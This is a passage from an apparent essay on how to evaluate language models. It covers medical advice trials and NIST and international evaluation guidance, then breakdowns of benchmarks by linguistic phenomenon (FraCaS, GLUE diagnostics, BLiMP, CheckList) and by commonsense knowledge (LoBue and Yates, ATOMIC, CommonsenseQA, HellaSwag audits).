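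The matching is rough, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. Two patients on the same drug may take it for different reasons, and a note may not contain everything the doctor knew. The models are also far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. But hospitals could repeat the check on newer models, and Alaa and colleagues propose that they do so on their own records and publish only the results. Patients' data would stay in the hospital, and developers could see which benchmarks predict performance in the kind of hospital they want to serve.

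### People who receive the advice

A model that did well on hospital records might suit a tool for doctors. It might still not help patients, because they can misread good advice or ignore it.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each participant read one of 27 symptom descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, then chose between emergency care, contacting a doctor, and treating the symptoms at home. Participants then saw advice about the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checker app, and chose again.

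| Source of advice | Participants | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 299 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 301 | 53.2% | 64.5% |

About two fewer people chose correctly after reading ChatGPT's advice than before, while about 34 more did after reading Ada's. Kopka and colleagues had predicted that both tools would help, since some language models and some symptom apps had slightly outperformed laypeople in earlier tests.

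Ada alone solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%. People who saw its advice therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the app's. Someone who read only the app's score would have overestimated how well its users decide.

Interviews with 24 other people suggest some reasons why advice goes unused. Some interviewees were suspicious of the data behind ChatGPT or found its answers generic, and some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. Interviewees generally used the tools to gather and analyse information but made the final decision themselves. The interviews can't show which of these, if any, caused the difference in the trial.

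The trial has limits that matter for anyone deciding about a chatbot today. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer to a standard question and couldn't ask follow-up questions. A live conversation might help them clear up a misunderstanding, or it might go worse because they forget to mention a symptom. They judged someone else's symptoms in a survey that took about four minutes, and their average age was about 31. No group chose a second time without advice, so the trial can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering. The trial took place in March 2024, and newer models may give clearer advice.

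People with more training may get more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The tasks in the two trials also differed, since these students were diagnosing rheumatic diseases, not deciding whether to see a doctor, so we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to the users. The student trial is a reason for a medical school to try a language model in class, but a health service can learn little from it about offering one to the public.

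Even within one speciality, a system can be promising for one job and unsuitable for another. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, trainees scored an average of 27 points higher than the strongest medical model, and experts 37 points higher. The best models got higher ratings than the experts for appropriate treatment (3.48 versus 2.96) but lower ratings for professional interviewing (3.72 versus 4.25). A clinic could use these results to justify a trial in which a model suggests treatments to a psychiatrist, but they are also a good reason not to let a model interview patients by itself.

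### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for testing language models on automated benchmarks. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes the draft's main audience as technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, and also asks for comments from people who buy AI systems or make business decisions about them.

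*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft under which evaluators should first record how they will use the results and what capability or construct they want to assess. They should then document what each benchmark measures, and whether that matches their goal directly or is only a proxy for it. MedQA, for example, directly measures how well a model answers licensing questions, and is a proxy for how well it diagnoses patients. According to the draft, automated benchmarks are less effective for evaluations that involve people, which would include the question Kopka and colleagues studied.

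NIST accepted comments until March 31, 2026, and does not appear to have published a final version by early December. International guidance completed in July still links to the initial draft.

That guidance comes from *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The UK's AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first best-practice document. *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It tells them to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, because the purpose affects everything else, including the metric. For example, a company that screens job applicants may want to avoid missing strong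 candidates or to avoid interviewing weak ones, and these aims call for different scoring.

The document also distinguishes benchmarks that are conceptually related to the goal from benchmarks that predict an outcome of interest. A hospital that uses MedQA because doctors need medical knowledge relies on a conceptual relation, which it can support with expert opinion. If the hospital expects the model with the higher MedQA score to diagnose more patients correctly, it relies on a prediction and needs data on patients to support it. The data that Alaa and colleagues collected do not support that prediction.

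The network also warns evaluators that automatic scoring can lead them to test abilities that a machine can easily grade instead of the ones they care about. But its guidance covers neither how to interpret results nor studies of whether people do better with a model than without it. An evaluator could follow it and still have no evidence about what happens when patients read the model's advice.

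In August 2026 NIST published a second draft, AI 200-2, and took comments on it until October 6. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives rather than around a benchmark. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) As Corporate Compliance Insights explains, an organisation sets its objectives before deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the evidence means. A hospital that wanted shorter waiting times might combine a benchmark of medical knowledge with a timed trial in its emergency department. The benchmark score would be one part of its evidence, and the hospital couldn't simply report that a system had "passed".

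NIST has since turned to *uplift*, or how much better people can do with AI than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on the subject, which NIST published on November 24 and is taking comments on until February 22.

### Models without a single application

All this advice is easiest to follow for a tool with one purpose, such as Ada. A general-purpose model has no single application. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* notes that developers traditionally built AI for specific uses, whereas people now take their symptoms to ChatGPT because it is easy to access and useful for many other things. Developers of a benchmark for such models can't foresee every use. If a form required them to name an application, they might invent a plausible one that had no influence on the benchmark's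 design.

HELM leaves much of this choice to users. It reports results separately for each scenario and for several qualities besides accuracy, such as robustness and efficiency, so users don't have to rely on one average that reflects somebody else's priorities. For example, a company that wants to summarise customer complaints overnight can look at the summarisation results and ignore speed, while one that wants to answer customers as they wait can give speed more weight.

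This works for readers who know what they need and can find it among the results, but the searches with BenchBrowser showed that finding it can be hard. And if every scenario tests a model on its own, a health service can't learn from any choice of scenarios whether patients make better decisions with the model's help.

Developers who leave the application open can still state an intended use. Liu and colleagues accept purposes unconnected with any application, such as comparing the linguistic abilities of models and people. Developers of an exam-based medical benchmark could say that it is for researchers who want to compare models' knowledge under exam conditions, and that nobody has shown that its rankings hold for real patients. A hospital could then see that it needs its own trial, and the developers wouldn't have to predict what any hospital might do.

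## Classifying the linguistic phenomena a test covers

A test description should also state the knowledge and skills that the items require. Linguists can specify part of this by listing phenomena such as negation, quantifiers ("every", "few"), subject-verb agreement, and coreference. If developers label each item with the phenomenon it tests, they can report a score for each phenomenon rather than only one overall score.

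Suppose the housing charity tries two systems on 100 questions about tenancy agreements, 20 of which depend on an exception such as "unless the landlord agrees in writing". Both systems score 80%. The first correctly answers 16 of the 20 questions with exceptions and 64 of the other 80. The second gets all 20 exceptions wrong but answers the rest correctly. A tenant who relies on the second system will eventually break the rules, and the charity can see this risk only in the profile.

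When each item has one label, the overall score is a weighted average of the profile:

overall score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

Here *a* is the accuracy on a phenomenon and *w* is that phenomenon's share of the items. The second system's overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The developers set the weights when they decide how many items to write for each phenomenon.

### Inference problems sorted by topic

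FraCaS, a mid-1990s project on computational semantics, published 346 inference problems sorted into nine topics. MacCartney's machine-readable version, *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, has 80 problems on quantifiers, 75 on time and 55 on ellipsis, the omission of words that the context supplies. The rest cover plurals, anaphora (pronouns and similar expressions), adjectives, comparatives, verbs, and attitudes such as believing.

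Each problem consists of one or more premises and a question, usually with the answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". If the premise is "Some delegates finished the survey on time" and the question is whether some delegates finished the survey, the answer is "yes". If the premise is "No delegate finished the report on time" and the question is whether no delegate finished the report, the answer is "don't know", since somebody may have finished it late. A system that has only learned that it can drop "on time" will get the first problem right and the second wrong.

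Linguists call a statement about what some delegates did *upward monotone* because it stays true when what they did is described more generally. A statement about what no delegate did is *downward monotone*. It stays true when the description becomes more specific, so "No delegate finished the report" entails that no delegate finished it on time.

According to *A Bilingual Treebank for the FraCaS Test Suite*, researchers used FraCaS to compare computational semantics systems, and all of its sentences are made up. Only eight problems concern verbs, so one answer changes the verb score by 12.5 points. A program that always answers "yes" gets about 52% overall. 41 of the answers don't fit any of the three standard ones. For example, given that few great tenors are poor, the original answer to whether there are poor tenors is "Not many".

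The GLUE diagnostic set roughly follows FraCaS in its choice of phenomena, but Wang and colleagues started from real sentences in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers. They edited each sentence to make a pair and labelled entailment in both directions, which gave 1,100 examples. They also tagged the phenomena in each pair, using four coarse categories that divide into 33 fine ones. The coarse categories are word meaning, sentence structure (who did what to whom), logic, and knowledge. For example, the pair "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird" is tagged for quantifiers and double negation. The second sentence entails the first, but not vice versa.

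The diagnostic results appear separately on the GLUE website and don't count towards the average. Wang and colleagues scored them with a correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples. The best system in the 2018 paper scored 0.28 on the full set, with 0.35 for sentence structure, 0.30 for word meaning, 0.23 for logic and 0.14 for knowledge.

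In the fine categories, the same system scored 0.85 on universal quantifiers and −0.03 on downward monotone contexts. Wang and colleagues read the examples and found that the word "all" often signalled the answer, so the high score is not good evidence that the system understood the word. The systems also treated deleted words as a sign of entailment, which works for "some delegates" and fails for "no delegate". The later HANS test targets this kind of shortcut. Wang and colleagues advise readers to compare models within a category rather than compare categories, because they picked the examples by hand and the categories may not be equally hard.

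### Minimal pairs

A model's score on an inference test depends on its knowledge of both grammar and the inference task. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by comparing only the probabilities a language model assigns to two sentences. The sentences form a *minimal pair*, meaning they are nearly identical but only one is grammatical. BLiMP has 67 kinds of pair, or *paradigms*, with 1,000 pairs each. The paradigms belong to 12 phenomena, six of which appear below with the accuracy of individual people and of GPT-2, the best model in the paper.

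| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9% | 88.1% |
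| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |

*Negative polarity items* are words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. *Argument structure* covers which objects a verb allows. An *island* is a part of a sentence that a question word can't move out of, so "which" can't move to the front without "bikes".

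A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The probability of a sentence *s* with words *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is the product

*P*(*s*) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

For *N* pairs, each with a grammatical sentence *g* and an ungrammatical sentence *b*,

accuracy = (number of pairs with *P*(*g*) > *P*(*b*)) ÷ *N*.

With invented probabilities for the casseroles, the calculation looks like this:

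| Word | Probability in "… disgust Kayla" | Probability in "… disgusts Kayla" |
|---|---|---|
| These | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| casseroles | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| disgust / disgusts | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Kayla | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
| Product | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The grammatical sentence is 12.5 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, so the model scores a point. It would score the same point if the grammatical sentence were only slightly more probable. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

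The rule counts every word, including words after the mistake. If "Kayla" had a probability of 0.02 after "disgusts", the ungrammatical sentence would have a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹² and the model would lose the point, even though it gave the right verb a higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues also tried scoring only the word where the sentences diverge. The average scores hardly changed, but the scores for some phenomena did.

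GPT-2 averaged 81.5%, individual people 88.6%, and a program that uses only the frequencies of short word sequences 61.2%. The majority vote of 20 people agreed with the answer key on 96.4% of pairs, so the human score again depends on how researchers combine the answers. GPT-2 scored close to people on agreement but well below them on islands and quantifiers.

Even these categories can be too broad. The filler-gap category tests what must follow "that" and question words such as "what", and GPT-2 scored 81.3% on it. Models mostly succeeded when the ungrammatical sentence lacked a necessary gap and failed when it had one it shouldn't have. Warstadt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not learned a general rule connecting the question word with its gap. Readers could not infer this from the category score alone.

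BLiMP's programs build the sentences from templates and a vocabulary of about 3,000 words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the sentences for having little variety in structure and often being implausible. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but reply that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the oddness can't explain a preference. This is a reasonable answer about plausibility but not about variety, because success on 1,000 pairs from one template doesn't show that a model can handle others.

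### Capabilities and test types

Companies that sell language software need to find faults before their customers do. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a method for this from software engineering and named it CheckList. A tester draws a grid. The rows are capabilities, and the paper suggests ten to start with, including vocabulary, negation, coreference and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

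- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples that any competent system should get right.
- An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant, and the output should stay the same.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change whose effect is known, such as adding an insult to a complaint.

The last two types don't need an answer key, so testers can run them on any text they have. The researchers tried the method on commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Each figure is the share of cases that a program failed in late 2019.

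| Capability and test type | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, minimum functionality | "The food is not poor" shouldn't be negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation, minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" shouldn't be negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Names, invariance | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" shouldn't matter | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
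| Vocabulary, directional expectation | Adding "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Microsoft's team had already tested its product on public benchmarks and on its own sets of negated sentences, but the team found many faults it hadn't known about in a five-hour session with CheckList.

Research systems with high benchmark scores had similar trouble. BERT scored 92.7% on SST-2, the film review task in GLUE. It still scored 91.5% on the reviews that contained a negation, so a developer who had only labelled SST-2 by phenomenon would have reported that BERT handled negation well. But it failed 84.8% of the sentences like the one about the plane. Most reviewers probably use other words that reveal their opinion, so a system can ignore "not" and still classify their reviews correctly. Labelling an item as containing a phenomenon therefore doesn't show that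 a system must understand the phenomenon to get the item right.

CheckList's own cells need the same care. BERT failed 98.4% of negated sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. But it also failed 94.6% of neutral sentences without negation, because its training data had only positive and negative labels, so the failure belongs in a different row from negation. The percentages also come from templates, so hundreds of failures can have a single cause, and a 100% failure rate doesn't predict how often customers will see an error.

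The list of capabilities helped more than the software did. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a version of BERT trained on the Quora question pairs. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 faults worth investigating, those with only the list found 5.5, and those with both the list and the software found 6.2. Each group had only six people, who judged the severity of the faults themselves, although another person who re-rated the faults got nearly the same totals.

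### Newer models on the same phenomena

BLiMP scores have risen less than one might expect over five years of larger models. Renduchintala and Bhatia (*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, 2026) report a score of 84.2% for Llama 3 70B, less than three points above GPT-2 in 2019, although Llama was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). On one paradigm, where a reflexive such as "himself" comes before the name it refers to, Llama scores 49.6%, which is no better than chance.

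They suspected that such constructions are just rare in ordinary text. They trained a small model on 100 million tokens, then trained it again after replacing 1% of the text with generated passages that contained about 3,000 sentences of the kind it had got wrong. Accuracy on the reflexives rose from 37.2% to 78.9%. Eight of the nine weakest paradigms improved, while random generated text gave no such improvement. So the small model could learn these contrasts, but the new sentences followed the same syntactic templates as the test, and the model may have learned the template more than the rule.

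A profile is also hard to interpret without its scoring rule. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), a version of BLiMP with controlled vocabulary, scored Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, in two ways. On pairs with common words, comparing the probabilities of the sentences gave 78.3%. Asking the model whether each sentence was acceptable and comparing the probabilities of "yes" gave 56.4%.

Holmes, from 2024, instead examines a model's internal computations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a grammatical property of a sentence from the numbers the model computes while reading it. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain information about the property. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes a streamlined version with about 200 datasets, grouped into morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. Holmes covers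 far more than BLiMP, including how sentences connect in a text. According to *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), Holmes's creators found that results on morphology (word forms) correlate highly with results on reasoning tasks.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), which reviews 147 probing studies, reports the familiar pattern that accuracy tends to be higher for agreement than for negation and argument structure. But a model may contain information that it doesn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a probe on BERT could recognise names with 96.7% accuracy, while versions of BERT trained for sentiment and for Quora questions made serious mistakes when a name changed.

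### How often a phenomenon occurs

FraCaS's authors wrote 80 problems about quantifiers, which make up 23% of the test. In BLiMP, 8 of the 67 paradigms, or 12%, cover islands. These percentages don't estimate how often people use the constructions. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that one of BLiMP's island types appears only in questions, which are rather rare in large text collections.

The weights can change the result considerably. GPT-2 scores 89.0% on subject–verb agreement and 70.6% on islands. The average of these two scores is 79.8% with equal weights, but 88.1% if an application has 95 cases of agreement for every 5 of islands. Developers could count the phenomena in a sample of real requests and publish the weights beside the profile. A rare phenomenon can still be the one that matters, though, as when tenants get into trouble over the few clauses in a contract that contain "unless".

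BLiMP mostly uses common words, so White and Arase rebuilt all 67 of its paradigms with words that, by their estimates, occur less than once in six million words of text. One pair is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and the same sentence with "lolled" instead of "lugged". Rare words made sentences far less probable, but usually affected both sentences in a pair, so accuracy dropped by only 0.6 to 2.6 points across seven models.

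The models lost points mainly on items that require knowledge of a particular word, such as whether "loll" takes an object. Accuracy on agreement did not drop much, because "these" signals that a plural should follow even when the noun is rare in the training data. Some of the lost points are weak evidence about grammar. One item requires knowing that a bhikkhuni (a Buddhist nun) is a woman, which many fluent English speakers would have to guess.

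### Phenomena in combination

A minimal pair deliberately isolates one contrast, but real sentences can combine several linguistic phenomena. For example, "No tenant who has not paid the deposit may keep any pet unless the landlord agreed before June" has negation inside negation, a polarity item, an exception and a date. A system could handle each of these separately and still misread the clause.

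For example, GPT-2 did well on subject–verb agreement in BLiMP, but its accuracy was 22 points lower when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake".

As with tasks and data sources, there are too many combinations of phenomena to test them all. The 33 fine categories of the GLUE diagnostic set form 528 pairs (33 × 32 ÷ 2), so its 1,100 examples, spread evenly, would provide about two per pair. For tenancy agreements, negation and exceptions would be an obvious pair to start with.

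### Other languages

All four of the original designs are in English, and a list of English phenomena doesn't transfer neatly to other languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) covers 101 languages with 128,321 pairs by testing only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. A program creates the pairs by taking real sentences from grammatically annotated collections and changing the form of the verb.

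A test of subject-verb agreement first has to establish that changing the verb's number creates a mistake in the language being tested. In Dutch, about 99% of plural subjects in the collections have a plural verb. In Turkish, when the subject comes first, 84% of plural subjects have a singular verb, and both forms are correct. A direct translation of the English test would have penalised models for preferring the normal Turkish form.

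The best large models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, both average 90.2%. They score about 98% on the languages with the most text online, but around 80% on the 60% of languages with the least. The Goldfish models, which are much smaller and each trained on a single language, beat every large model in 14 languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test fairly simple because Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones.

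*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) added polarity items in 33 languages. Gemma 3 27B averages 97.9%. The 12 multilingual models average 98.5% on English but 77.7% on Icelandic. They also do worse on pairs that a simple count of word sequences gets wrong (87.7%, against 94.5% on the others), so Güven and colleagues want every such benchmark to include the score from simple counting.

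The English result seems odd next to BLiMP, where Llama 3 70B gets 63.8% on a paradigm about "only" and "ever", but the two tests use the same label for different items. BLiMP's 7,000 polarity pairs all use the word "ever", as Güven and colleagues point out, while theirs use many words in mostly natural sentences. Reviewers flagged 30% of the English pairs they checked from Güven and colleagues' set because the "wrong" sentence was acceptable or the contrast failed in some other way. This isn't an error rate for the whole set, because two thirds of each sample were pairs on which models had the strongest preferences. The researchers then corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

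Some phenomena have no English counterpart, so a test that covers them needs its own list. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), for Quebec French, includes past participle agreement, which depends on the auxiliary verb and the position of the object. Other phenomena have the same name as an English one but are different. On *TatBLiMP* (2026), a test of Tatar with 1,248 pairs, Gemma 4 31B gets 92.4%, and Qwen3 32B gets 81.1% overall and 51.2% on "island effects". The Tatar items in that category test whether a question word stands inside or outside a participial clause, which differs from the English restriction.

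## Classifying the commonsense knowledge a test requires

Test items also require knowledge that even a complete list of linguistic phenomena would leave out. For example, a reader must know where people usually walk dogs to infer from "Priya is walking her dog" that she is probably outdoors. Researchers call this commonsense knowledge, but the tests they label "commonsense" have little in common. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, study four popular ones. Physical IQA (PIQA) covers how to do things with objects, Social IQA covers why people act as they do and how others react, HellaSwag covers what happens next, and WinoGrande covers what an ambiguous reference means. A system could know how to dry a wet shoe but not why a guest brings flowers, so readers learn very little from a score reported only as "90% on commonsense".

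Researchers disagree about whether a country's capital is commonsense knowledge. LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, include the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, use the capital of the United States as an example of knowledge that isn't commonsense.

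### Writing out the missing knowledge

LoBue and Yates studied what knowledge people need to solve textual entailment problems. They started with 600 pairs of texts from RTE-5, one of the collections behind GLUE's RTE task. They excluded pairs in which text 1 doesn't settle whether text 2 is true, and pairs that a reader can decide mostly from grammar, synonyms and other knowledge of language. For each of the remaining 108, one of them wrote a *proof*, a chain of steps from text 1 to the answer that states the knowledge missing from the text. This took more than three months and produced 221 statements of knowledge.

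In one problem, text 1 is a CNN report about Nadya Suleman, who gave birth to octuplets in January. Four of the babies have since come home, where she also has six other children. Text 2 says that she has 14 children. The proof has two steps:

1. Octuplets are eight children (a definition).
2. 8 + 6 = 14 (arithmetic).

Text 1 therefore entails text 2. A system that only adds the numbers in the second sentence gets ten and answers incorrectly. A stricter reader might add a third step, the assumption that the report mentions all of Suleman's children. LoBue and Yates acknowledge that a different proof of the same answer might need different knowledge.

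LoBue and Yates sorted the statements into 20 types. They then had five undergraduates with no background in language processing assign a type to each statement, and used Fleiss's kappa to measure how much the students agreed.

| Type | Example | Share of statements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia | 16.5% | 0.93 |
| Functionality | A person has only one father | 8.7% | 0.66 |
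| Definition | A "seat" holds one person | 7.8% | 0.63 |
| Preconditions | A naturalised citizen of a country wasn't born there | 7.1% | 0.78 |
| Support/opposition | Someone who founds a group supports it | 6.6% | 0.68 |
| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people | 6.1% | 0.97 |
| Membership | A minister is part of the government | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| Cause and effect | Someone welcomed into an organisation then belongs to it | 4.9% | 0.59 |
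| Synecdoche | The president of Russia represents Russia | 4.4% | 0.83 |
| Parts | Forests have trees | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| Prominent relationship | "Da Vinci's Mona Lisa" means that he painted it | 3.8% | 0.15 |
| Accountability | A nation's military is responsible for its bombings | 3.3% | 0.80 |
| Omniscience | The report mentions every charge against the accused | 3.3% | 0.83 |
| Argument types | Whoever adopts a child is a person | 3.1% | 0.18 |
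| Simultaneous conditions | An organisation pays the people it employs | 2.8% | 0.20 |
| Mutual exclusivity | Government and the media rarely employ the same person at once | 2.7% | 0.64 |
| Probabilistic dependency | Two falls in share prices are stronger evidence of a weak economy than one | 2.2% | 0.30 |
| Cultural/situational | A half-hour drive is "near" | 2.1% | 0.27 |
| Public entities | Berlusconi is prime minister of Italy | 1.4% | 0.43 |
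| Transitivity | If A supports B and B supports C, A supports C | 1.4% | 0.46 |

Overall agreement was 0.678, but it ranged from nearly perfect for arithmetic to barely above chance for prominent relationships. LoBue and Yates blame unclear wording for the lowest figures. Until the wording improves, a separate score for "argument types" would mean little, because people can't agree on which items belong there. The frequencies also depend on a rule for overlapping categories. "Canberra is part of Australia" could be geography or parts, and the students were told to choose geography in such cases.

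The 20 types cover 215 of the 221 statements, or 97%. The statement that motorcycle manufacturers often sponsor racing teams, for example, fits none of the types. LoBue and Yates drew up the types from these same statements, so the list might fit new problems less well.

### Causes, effects and intentions

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) started with everyday events instead of test items. Their *ATOMIC* is a collection of 877,108 pieces of if-then knowledge, not a benchmark. They took about 24,000 event phrases from stories, books and other texts, replaced the people in them with X and Y, and asked crowdworkers what probably came before and after each event. Each answer belongs to one of nine relations. The examples below come from the paper, and a dash means that the paper gives no example for that event.

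| Kind | Relation | "X calls the police" | "X pays Y a compliment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | X's intention | To report a crime | To be nice |
| Cause | What X needs to do first | Dial 911 | – |
| Effect | How X feels | – | Good |
| Effect | What X wants to do next | Explain everything to the police | Chat with Y |
| Effect | What happens to X | X starts to panic | – |
| Effect | How others feel | Worried | Flattered |
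| Effect | What others want to do next | Send some officers | Compliment X back |
| Effect | What happens to others | – | Y smiles |
| Description | What X is like | Lawful, responsible | Caring |

The relations separate causes from effects and X from other people. They also separate things people choose to do, such as explaining everything to the police, from things that just happen to them, such as panicking. A developer who labelled items this way could find that a system answers correctly about what to do before calling the police but not about how the neighbours will feel about it.

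On average, other crowdworkers accepted 86.2% of the answers as valid. They accepted 95% of the answers about how X feels but only 78% of those about what X is like, so a test of what X is like would need its answer key checked more carefully.

### What each list can show

LoBue and Yates drew their list from test items, so it describes the knowledge those items require but can't show what the test leaves out. ATOMIC's relations come from a view of what people infer when they hear about an event. Researchers can use them to find gaps in a test, but not to learn how often the test needs each relation.

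The lists overlap on causes and preconditions and differ almost everywhere else. ATOMIC has no relation for definitions or sums, so neither step of the octuplets proof fits in it. LoBue and Yates have no separate type for feelings, so the knowledge that a compliment makes someone feel flattered would count as cause and effect. A developer could use both kinds of list, first writing down the knowledge that each item needs and then checking the result against a broader theory, but few seem to do the check. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) describes many question answering tests in this area as ad hoc, with little evidence of a formal theory behind them.

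The way test items are written can unintentionally determine the mix of knowledge they require. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) adapted LoBue and Yates's knowledge types and used them to label 100 of its own questions, allowing several types per question.

| Knowledge | Share of CommonsenseQA questions |
|---|---|
| Spatial (what is found near what) | 41% |
| Cause and effect | 23% |
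| Parts | 23% |
| Purpose | 18% |
| Membership | 17% |
| Social conventions | 15% |
| Activities | 8% |
| Definitions | 6% |
| Preconditions | 3% |

Spatial knowledge is probably the most common type because crowdworkers wrote the questions around related concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and 47.3% of the questions started from its "at location" relation. One asks where you wouldn't want a fox (a hen house). Causal knowledge is needed more often here than in LoBue and Yates's 108 problems, where the students found about 11 statements of cause and effect, enough for at most about 10% of the problems. A score on one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to a score on the other, although both require "commonsense".

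### Davis's survey

In 2023 the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a survey of 139 commonsense benchmarks that use text, images, video or simulations. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), he found narrow coverage, noisy annotation and poorly defined constructs. Davis distinguishes common sense from facts that people learn from books or at school. It is common sense, for example, that nobody can walk from Central Park to the Golden Gate Bridge in fifteen minutes. *Dialectical language model evaluation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that most of the benchmarks contain a lot of "what is clearly common knowledge" and many contain obscure encyclopedic facts.

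Do and colleagues tested this complaint on two benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. Three postgraduate researchers labelled 100 random items from each, deciding by majority whether an item needed commonsense or "referenced" knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, laws and encyclopedias. They judged that 27% of the CommonsenseQA items and 56% of the CommonsenseQA 2.0 items needed referenced knowledge, with margins of error of about ten percentage points. One CommonsenseQA 2.0 item is the statement that electrons are smaller than mesons.

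These percentages depend on how commonsense is defined. Do and colleagues associate definitions and provable facts with referenced knowledge, so by their criteria the octuplets problem would probably require no commonsense. They also report that models tend to do worse on items that require commonsense. On 300 CommonsenseQA items, for example, Gemini Pro scored 76% on those that require it and 81% on the others. The published percentages imply that only 67 of the items did not require commonsense, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

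Items can also be labeled with the wrong answer. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) cite audits of commonsense benchmarks in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of the original labels.

### HellaSwag without the question

Developers still report HellaSwag scores for new models, so its faults matter more than those of most benchmarks. Each item gives the start of a passage and four possible endings. In an example from *HellaSwag* (2019), a woman chases a dog to give it a bath, and the right ending is that she gets it wet and it runs away again. The passages and correct endings come from descriptions of videos and from WikiHow, a website of instructions. The original GPT model generated the wrong endings, and a filtering procedure selected ones that a language model would score as plausible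 but people would find nonsensical.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), first released as "What the HellaSwag?", used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 items in the public validation set. People also labelled a sample, and agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with one another.

| Fault | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Wrong endings that are absurd in themselves | 85.1% |
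| Language errors in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Language errors in the passage | 30.9% |
| Language errors in the correct ending | 24.1% |
| More than one correct ending | 8.0% |
| A better ending than the one in the key | 1.1% |

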